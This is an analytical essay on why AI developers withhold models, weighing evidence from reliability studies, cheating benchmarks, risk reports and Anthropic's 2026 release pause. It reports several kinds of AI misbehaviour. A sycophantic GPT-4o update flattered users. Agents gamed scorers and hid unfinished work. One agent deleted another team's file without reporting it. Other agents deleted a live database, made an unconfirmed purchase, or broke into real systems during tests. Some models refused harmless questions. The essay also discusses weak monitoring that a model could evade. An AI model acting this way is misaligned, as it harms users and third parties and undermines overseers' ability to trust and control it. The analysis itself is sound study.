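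## Released models that proved unreliable

OpenAI went on selling GPT-5.6 Sol while it delayed the better-behaved Astra. If developers often sell unreliable models, unreliability can't explain many of their decisions to withhold one. The share of unstable models that developers withhold, which is an input to Bayes' rule, would then be low, perhaps well below the 60% in the invented example. The evidence suggests that this share is low, but outsiders can't put a figure on it because they see the unreliable models that companies release and rarely hear about the ones they drop.

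In November 2022, Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientific work. Users soon got it to write convincing nonsense, including references to papers that did not exist. Meta took the demonstration down after three days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that agreed with people too readily, a fault called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had wanted to improve the model's personality. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version instead validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

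A sycophantic model flatters every user, so its answers depend on what each one seems to want to hear. If two people in the same situation ask whether to quit their jobs, and one sounds eager and the other reluctant, the model may tell both that they are right. This makes its output unreliable, because a small change in wording can reverse the advice. OpenAI did not publish how often this happened.

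The update combined several changes, including new uses of customer feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. In reinforcement learning, a response earns a score that combines several signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

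To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If only the main signal counts, the honest answer wins 8 to 6. If approval makes up 30% of the score, the flattering answer wins 6.9 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, much like the new training signal, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in it.

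Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, noticed that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but OpenAI had no test for it in its launch process. The company considered withholding the update because of the testers' impressions but launched it because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

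By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. A company that can undo a release this quickly has less reason to withhold a doubtful model than one about to publish weights, which it cannot take back.

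OpenAI also disclosed that it had used its tests for false statements and deception mostly to track progress, not to block launches directly. So in April 2025, a poor result on those tests would not by itself have kept a model from the public. OpenAI promised to start treating such faults, along with unreliability and bad personality, as possible reasons to stop a launch. If it has kept that promise, a decision by OpenAI to withhold a model is better evidence of unreliability now than it was then.

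### How consistently models on sale answer easy questions

Output reliability also varies widely among models that companies knowingly keep on the market. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote three variants of each question by changing details such as names, word order or the layout of an image, which gave them 136 families of four questions. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used the results to estimate the chance that it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

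The chance was 92.4% for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 18.6% for the worst, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It was only 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to everyone in September 2026, and 73.7% for its successor, Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one try but by 29.4 points over sixteen tries.

The test probably makes models look worse than they would on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had failed. Most of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The models also had no calculator, search engine or other software. Using a Google model to grade the answers might have favoured Google's models, though OpenAI's took the top two places.

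People make mistakes on these questions too. Working alone with pen and paper, they answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, while the five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The comparison is rough because people saw only the original questions and because the researchers had dropped any question that more than one of four people got wrong. Nobody asked people to answer the same question four times, so there is no human equivalent of the 92.4%.

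Some failures came from safeguards. Kelly and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer, and Anthropic's models sometimes refused these harmless questions. Counting refusals as correct would have raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63.0% to 67.4%. For some models, the amount of reasoning mattered much more. GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 92.4% to 74.3% when the researchers switched it from a very high reasoning setting to a low one.

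### How often agents cheat

Security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly, or if it crosses a boundary it should have respected. Cheating is mainly a behavioural safety problem, but it can also make output less reliable, because an agent that fools the scorer may present unfinished work as finished.

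*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Gray Swan runs each version of a scenario five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a store of files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

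The 20 models scored between 0.8% and 62.8%. The table lists some of these scores beside the results from Kelly and colleagues, though the two tests may not have used the same settings.

| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all sixteen | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 8.0% |
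| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 62.8% |

A more consistent model can still behave worse. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for example, answered easy questions more consistently than Claude Opus 5.5 but cheated more than four times as often.

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating score runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models may be due to chance, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. An agent can cheat only if a task offers a way to, and many real tasks don't, so a customer of Gemini 3.8 Flash should not expect it to cheat in 62.8% of its work. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the tasks are fair.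 The company pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

The wording of a task can also change the result completely. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra played chess in a test of "your ability". Astra used a separate chess program in all 20 games and did not mention it in its final answer. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as the model's own thinking. In the next five games, Astra did not use the program, and it lost. It is debatable whether Astra cheated in the first version or reasonably took "your ability" to include its tools.

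Cheating also occurs in both released and withheld models. UK AISI found that all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined took prohibited shortcuts in hacking tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder gives examples from GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone could buy by then, and from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld. UK AISI treats its results as minimum estimates because it used another language model to detect the cheating, and that model may have missed some cases.

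### Agents that do the same task five times

Other research covers agents that work for longer and use tools. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the most recent. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 research problems that require web browsing and work with files, and from the airline help desk in τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of mistakes such as wrong answer keys.

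The researchers also set each model's temperature to zero where they could. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, so at zero a model should in theory give the same answer to the same prompt every time. The results still varied, partly because computers round numbers slightly differently when they process other customers' requests at the same time.

Over two years of new models, accuracy rose considerably but reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on the help desk and barely visible on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a problem. Many models also did worse when the researchers rephrased a request without changing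 its meaning.

These results come from two sets of tasks and one way of connecting each model to its tools, and they don't cover the newest models. But companies were selling the tested models with these faults, which is further evidence that inconsistent output alone seldom keeps a model off the market.

### Why an unreliable model can be worth buying

In many jobs a person checks the model's work. Suppose a job takes T minutes by hand, checking the model's attempt takes c minutes, and the model is right with probability p. If the person catches every mistake and then does the job by hand, the average time is

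c + (1 − p) × T,

which is less than T whenever p is greater than c ÷ T. If a job takes 30 minutes and a check takes 5, the model saves time as long as it is right more than 17% of the time. One that is right two-thirds of the time would cut the average to 15 minutes. That was the lower end of the success rate that Apple found unacceptable for Siri, but a programmer who can run an automatic test might be delighted with it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews their work before it takes effect.

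A model saves almost no time when checking its work takes nearly as long as doing the job. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, the most frequent concern about AI was its unreliability, including the effort of verifying its output.

Some mistakes do little harm. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. It rates about 79% as negligible or minor, meaning the user lost nothing or could recover the loss, and 3.4% as severe. Nobody verified the complaints, and a language model assigned the ratings. The collection can't show how often agents misbehave, because it doesn't count the tasks that went well.

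Software can hide some failures by trying again, provided that it can recognise a wrong answer. In results from Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, was right 74.8% of the time on one try, and at least one of four tries was right 85.4% of the time. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the figure rose only from 97.8% to 97.9%, because nearly all of its remaining mistakes were on questions that it got wrong every time. On average, about half of the models' shortfall over sixteen tries came from questions that they never answered correctly, where retrying doesn't help.

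### Where checking and retrying fail

These remedies don't work when an agent acts without supervision and its mistakes are hard to undo. Retrying a refund, for example, may pay the customer twice. Rabanser and colleagues note that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and that OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the required user confirmation. In their own help-desk tests, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. They conclude that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest could be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

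Checking also fails when users can't recognise a mistake. New York City's chatbot for businesses gave illegal advice, and its users were presumably asking because they didn't know the law. The GPT-4o update was even harder to check, because its bad answers were the ones users wanted to hear. OpenAI said that many more people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Users often can't test such advice or ask a colleague to review it.

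A developer can reasonably sell a model that is too unreliable for some production uses, because each customer can decide which uses it is good enough for. A bank, for example, might reject Gemini 3.8 Flash for unattended payments and still use it to draft internal summaries.

### Whether a low bar makes withholding more telling

Someone could argue from this evidence that withholding a model is a worse sign than it would be in a more careful industry. If companies will sell a model that cheats in more than half of its test runs, then a model too unreliable to sell must be very unreliable indeed.

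The argument is sound if unreliability was the reason for withholding the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strict developer withholds the least reliable 30 of every 100 models, while a lenient one withholds only the least reliable 5. If neither withholds models for any other reason, all the withheld models are unreliable, and those withheld by the lenient developer are much less reliable on average.

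Suppose both developers also withhold one in five of their other models because of cost, fear of misuse or government pressure. The strict developer withholds 30 models for unreliability and 14 for other reasons, so 68% of its withheld models failed its reliability standard. The lenient developer withholds 5 for unreliability and 19 for other reasons, so only 21% of its withheld models failed its standard. A model that fails a lower standard is less reliable, but a withheld model is also less likely to have failed that standard.

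An outsider might care less about the developer's standard than about whether the model is among the least reliable 30. The lenient developer withholds the worst 5 of those and one in five of the other 25, so 10 of its 24 withheld models, or 42%, are among the least reliable 30. Learning that it has withheld a model should therefore raise the outsider's estimate from 30% to 42%, compared with 68% for the strict developer.

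Even when a company admits that it held a model back because it was unreliable, the model is not necessarily very bad. Apple delayed Siri features that one of its own executives said competitors might have launched.

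## Evidence that separates the explanations

The bare news that a developer has withheld a model is weak evidence of instability. In the earlier example where developers withhold half of their stable models, it raised the probability only from 30% to 34%. To do better, an outsider has to look at what else the developer does with the model, such as selling the same weights in another product or letting its own engineers depend on them. The six main explanations for withholding lead to different expectations:

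| Explanation | Same weights on general sale? | What changes before release | Live use by staff or partners | Repeated runs by outsiders | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable output | No | Weights, or the system around them | Little, or closely checked | Inconsistent results | Missed release dates |
| Unsafe behaviour | No, or only with fewer permissions | Weights, monitoring, permissions | Limited, even for staff | Occasional unauthorised actions | Incident reports, internal pauses |
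| Fear of misuse | Often, with filters | Filters and checks on users | Heavy, by vetted users | Good, even on harmful tasks | Limits by subject or profession |
| Cost or capacity | Perhaps, at a high price | Price, efficiency, number of chips | Small in volume | Good | Tight rate limits, outages |
| Competitive advantage | No | Possibly nothing | Heavy, by the developer's own staff | Good, if outsiders may test at all | Release soon after a rival's |
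| Government pressure | Until the order, or where it doesn't apply | Permission | Heavy until the order | No particular result | An order, letter or official request |

Several explanations can be true of the same model, so evidence for one doesn't refute the others. Each piece of evidence can also be misleading.

### The weights on sale and the changes before release

The strongest evidence that a withheld model is not too unstable for production is a publicly sold product with the same weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, shared an underlying model, so erratic output could not explain why Anthropic restricted only one of them. Such pairs are rare, though, and outsiders have to rely on the developer's statement that the weights match. A public release also shows only that the developer didn't think any faults in the weights were bad enough to keep the model from customers.

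If the withheld model has no twin, an outsider can compare it with the version that eventually goes on sale. New filters suggest that the developer was worried about misuse, and a large price cut suggests that the old version was expensive to run. New weights are weaker evidence of a fault in the model, because developers also retrain models to refuse dangerous requests, as OpenAI did with Astra.

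Comparing the old and new versions on harmless tasks, such as sorting invoices or fixing ordinary bugs, can help separate the explanations. If retraining affected only refusals, the two versions should be about equally consistent on these tasks. If the developer was repairing unreliable output, the new version should be noticeably more consistent. A partner that used both versions could make this comparison, but the public can't because it never had the old one.

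### Reliance by staff and partners

Anthropic's staff relied heavily on the unreleased Model 2, which the company considered a "noticeable improvement on Mythos 5" for many internal tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). An engineering team would be unlikely to keep using a model that slowed its work when it had a better one.

But staff can put up with faults more easily than customers can, because they know the model's habits, can check its code and can ask the people who trained it what went wrong. They may also use it mainly for work where one success is enough. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. A computer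 could check every step of the proof, so it didn't matter how many earlier attempts had failed. The proof is therefore almost no evidence that the model would process the same insurance claim correctly every time, even though it is very strong evidence of the model's ability.

Partners have less reason than the developer to flatter the model, but the developer selects them. Suppose a model fails at half of the tasks businesses want it to do. A developer with a thousand applicants can still easily find ten whose tasks the model does well, and all ten may praise it sincerely. Their praise is even weaker evidence if they use the model for free. A partner that pays full price, uses the model in a live product and renews its contract provides much stronger evidence than one that contributes a quotation to the launch announcement.

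As with Astra, reduced access for the developer's own staff suggests a worry about unauthorised actions, not just misuse by customers. A chip shortage might also explain it, so it matters whether the company limits how much the model is used or what it is permitted to do.

### Repeated runs by outside testers

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) shows why the number of runs matters. In a UK AISI hacking exercise, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

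The result is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave for a paying customer, because UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its normal practice at the time, and the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on models such as Fable 5 were off. It is also weak evidence that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 because of unsafe behaviour, since Fable 5 was on general sale.

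Developers' own results are harder to use, because developers choose which tests to publish. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. It is also hard to tell whether training has made a model behave well or has only taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but a developer could train a model to pass a familiar reliability test in much the same way. An outside tester with private tasks avoids the problem as long as the developer can't choose which results are published.

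### Prices, outages and timing

High prices, tight rate limits and frequent outages suggest a shortage of capacity, as they did when OpenAI launched GPT-4.5. If a developer's older products keep going down, it may not have enough chips to add a larger model. But a price can be high because customers will pay it, and an outage can have nothing to do with chips. Google's Gemini outage in February 2026, for example, began with a configuration change in a safety filter.

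Timing is the easiest sign to over-interpret. If a company releases a withheld model three days after a competitor's launch, that alone is almost no evidence that it was saving the model for that moment, because such coincidences can be common. Suppose the company has four competitors, each of which launches something notable about every 60 days, at random. A launch then happens every 15 days on average, and the chance that at least one falls within a week of any given date is about 61%. A habit of releasing models just after rivals do, after long periods without any reported technical change, would be stronger evidence.

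Fundraising creates a similar ambiguity. A company about to sell shares has a reason to advertise a model that nobody can test. But its lawyers also read its announcements more carefully than usual, and its prospectus has to describe risks that the company would not mention in a launch post.

### Admissions and legal duties

A company's statement is more credible when it damages the company. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic admits that its search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a fourth, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August while preparing transcripts to share with METR, the independent evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no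 other case as serious.

Outsiders have good reason to believe Anthropic's admission that its first search was incomplete, because it is hard to see what the company gained by making it. The admission was not entirely spontaneous, since METR might have found the incident in the transcripts anyway. It also concerns a model that Anthropic later sold, which is another reason not to treat misbehaviour as distinctive of withheld models.

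Some apparent admissions do a company less harm. "Our model is too dangerous to sell" sounds like a confession but can work as an advertisement, and a company may admit a small fault to distract from a larger one. Statements to officials can also be self-serving. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. One is that the company told Congress in a letter that the hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, and later retreated from the letter.

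A developer's silence about a model can be more informative when the law requires disclosure, but current laws require little public disclosure about models that nobody can buy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it. For models used internally, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. The act also covers only extreme harm, roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A developer can therefore comply without disclosing that an unreleased model makes routine errors, such as misreading invoices.

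In the European Union, most duties under the AI Act start when a company puts a general-purpose model on the market. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the act's threshold for systemic risk, which it may learn before release. But the notice goes to the Commission, and the threshold depends mainly on the computation used in training. According to the act's preamble, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

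Stock-market law covers more subjects but leaves companies more room to stay silent. A company listed in the United States may not mislead investors about anything important to them, which could include an unreleased model. But in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements prohibits half-truths, not pure silence. A company therefore risks liability if it tells investors that a withheld model is performing superbly and omits that it fails half its tests. It usually doesn't if it never mentions the model, though a prospectus must meet stricter standards. Anthropic became subject to these rules in 2026, when it filed a prospectus and listed its shares.

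Grossman's disclosure argument assumed that sellers cannot lie and that buyers can draw conclusions from silence. These laws help with the first assumption for some kinds of statement, but mostly leave companies free to stay silent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes mandatory testing and embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he also proposes that companies assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Even these rules would focus on danger, so an outsider would still depend on the developer, a partner or a leak to learn whether an unreleased model gives consistent answers.

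### METR's reading of the unredacted report

Private evidence can change an assessment even when a company has published a great deal. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers both Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. According to the blog rud.is (2026), readers of the public version could learn that Anthropic's monitoring did not cover all use of its agents and could be disabled in simple ways. The specific weaknesses appeared only in the unredacted version. Anthropic said it wanted to keep them out of search indexes and training data, which is reasonable because a future model might learn from them how to avoid monitoring.

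METR's reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low in July. This was their best guess, and they based it mainly on the models' limited abilities, giving less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

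The rating stayed the same, but the reason for it changed, and the reason affects how long the rating is likely to last. Good monitoring might also protect people from the next model, but the current model's limited ability won't, because the next model will be more capable.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text. The veto is less of a worry because METR's review was critical. If it had been favourable, readers could not have known whether Anthropic had blocked harsher ones.

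METR had much more access for its next assessments. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, used extensive private data. Anthropic had concluded in its August report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research, the point at which it thought self-improving AI might become a concern. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

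METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is direct evidence that competition leads companies to withhold test results, and a reason not to assume that a missing result is bad. It doesn't prove that competition also leads them to withhold models.

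These reviews all concern severe risks and don't measure output reliability. Nobody has published a comparable review of whether an unreleased model consistently gives correct answers.

### Combining two pieces of evidence

An outsider can combine several signs with the same rule as before, by multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio of each sign:

odds after = odds before × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

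Suppose the outsider starts at 34% and then learns two things. First, a partner is paying to use the withheld model in production. If this happens with 30% of unstable withheld models and 60% of stable ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.5. Second, an outside tester has published good results from repeated runs. If 30% of unstable models and 75% of stable ones would get such results, the ratio is 0.4. All these numbers are invented.

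1. A probability of 34% means odds of 34 to 66, or 0.52.
2. The partner's paid use halves the odds to 0.26, which is a probability of about 20%.
3. The repeated runs multiply the odds by 0.4, giving 0.10.
4. Odds of 0.10 are a probability of 0.10 ÷ 1.10, or about 9%.

The calculation assumes that the two signs are independent once one knows whether the model is stable. Among unstable models, those with a paying partner must be no more likely than the rest to do well in the tests, and the same must hold among stable models. This could easily be false. If the partner decided to pay only because it had read the tester's results, its decision adds no evidence beyond those results. If the outsider has already counted one sign, they should then give the other much less weight, and in the extreme case none.

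Selective publication matters just as much. Suppose the developer hires five testers, publishes only the best result, and doesn't mention the other four. If the tests are independent, an unstable model has an 83% chance of doing well in at least one, and a stable model is almost certain to. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.83 instead of 0.4, and the outsider should put the probability that the model is unstable at about 18%, twice as high. It is therefore worth finding out whether the tester could have published a bad result before relying on a good one.

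Missing a release date that the company itself announced, as Apple did with Siri, can be evidence of instability. If such a miss is three times as likely when the product is unstable as when it is stable, it raises the probability of instability from 34% to 61%.

A final figure as low as 9% makes instability an unlikely explanation, but an outsider still doesn't know why the developer withheld the model. Paid use and good results in repeated runs are compatible with fear of misuse and government pressure, and often with high costs.

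### Anthropic's pause on general release

A current case shows how far these tests can go before all the evidence is in. On 30 November 2026 Amodei described three separate decisions at Anthropic:

- The company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse.
- It had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls.
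- It had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to at least January.

News coverage confused these decisions. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei on the first two decisions but applies the six weeks to the release of an existing model. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) describes the training delay in detail under a headline about a release. The distinction matters because a training run that has not started can't have produced an unstable model. The training delay also leaves customers' access to current models unchanged, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Only the first decision counts as withholding as defined here.

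#### How the explanations fare so far

Amodei's stated reason for pausing releases was that the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. This reason is about filters, which matches the fear-of-misuse row of the table, and it is specific enough to check later. It also fits the company's earlier decision to withhold Mythos Preview until it had safeguards that it considered strong enough for Fable 5.

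The second decision, to limit internal use, fits unsafe behaviour better. Six days before the essay, Mills cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their unreleased models could be safely released. The sources said the models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

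Unsafe behaviour is therefore a plausible second reason for the pause on releases. But Amodei did not say that the model with limited internal use was among those whose release the company had paused. The anonymous sources in Mills's article describe powerful models that evade control, not inconsistent ones. Nothing else in the announcement or the coverage suggests unreliable output.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. But Anthropic had paused some training once before because of bad behaviour, according to Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The company had previously said that it would not need such a pause if its guardrails were followed, so its word on this subject is not enough by itself. However, Amodei (2026) had already called in September for slower improvement in models'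 capabilities, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so the argument for delay was not invented to cover a fault found in November.

The evidence on capacity is thin. Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, and Rojas lists inference, the work of running models for users, among the areas they came from. A company that was withholding models because it lacked the capacity to run them would be unlikely to take people away from that work. But nobody has reported how many people left inference or how much spare capacity Anthropic has.

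Competitive advantage is harder to rule out. Anthropic can use unreleased models for research while competitors can't study them, and the Riemann proof shows that at least one such model is very useful. However, the company has limited internal use of one model and said it would try waiting 14 days before using new frontier models to help develop their successors. If it were withholding models mainly to get ahead, it would want its researchers to start using them at once. But 14 days is short, and the advantage could resume afterwards. As for government pressure, neither Johnson nor Nolan reports any order or request.

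#### The share price and the critics

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reports. The price would more likely have fallen if investors had concluded that the company's next products didn't work. But they were reacting to several pieces of news, including weekend rumours, which Anthropic had not confirmed, that its AI had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The shares had also been trading for less than a month, so a large movement on one morning might mean very little.

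The rise makes the announcement a weaker sign of caution, even if Amodei was sincere, because the company hasn't obviously given anything up. For a company worth $1 trillion, 7% is $70 billion. But Anthropic could not have been sure of this reaction in advance, and the pause on releases may still cost it revenue.

Critics have mostly objected that Anthropic is doing too little. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can recover much of the lost time. If the estimate is roughly right, the training delay was a gesture that set Anthropic back very little. That supports people who suspect a publicity motive, but only for the training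 delay, because Lifland's figure doesn't cover the pause on releases.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less suspicious of the company's motives and argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company. At other times, Mowshowitz writes, other considerations force its decisions in ways that outsiders can't easily see. If that happened here, a capacity problem or a private warning from officials could have caused a decision that Anthropic presents as its own. Neither critic suggests that the models give inconsistent answers.

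At the start of December 2026, fear of misuse is the best-supported explanation for the pause on releases, but unsafe behaviour is also a serious possibility.

#### What to look for next

The most useful evidence will come when Anthropic ends the pause. If it releases a filtered model to everyone and the same weights without some filters to vetted users, as it has done since June, its stated reason will look right. The case would be stronger if the system card also reported classifier scores from before and after the pause and showed little change in the model itself.

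If the card instead reports new training against unauthorised actions, or Anthropic releases the model with fewer permissions than its predecessors, unsafe behaviour was probably a larger part of the reason than Amodei implied in his remark about classifiers. A much cheaper or smaller model would suggest that cost was a reason. If Anthropic announced better classifiers but still withheld the models without giving a new reason, that would also be suspicious.

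Outsiders may learn something before then. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic with what the company calls "employee-like access". Anything they publish about the paused models would be stronger evidence if Anthropic hadn't redacted it and the evaluators had repeated their tests. Anthropic's financial filings are also worth reading, because the company can't tell investors that safeguards are the only reason for a delay if it knows a faulty product is an important cause.

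Output reliability will be the hardest of these to check. An outside tester would need to give one of the paused models the same ordinary tasks many times, compare its results with Fable 5.2's, and be free to publish a bad result.
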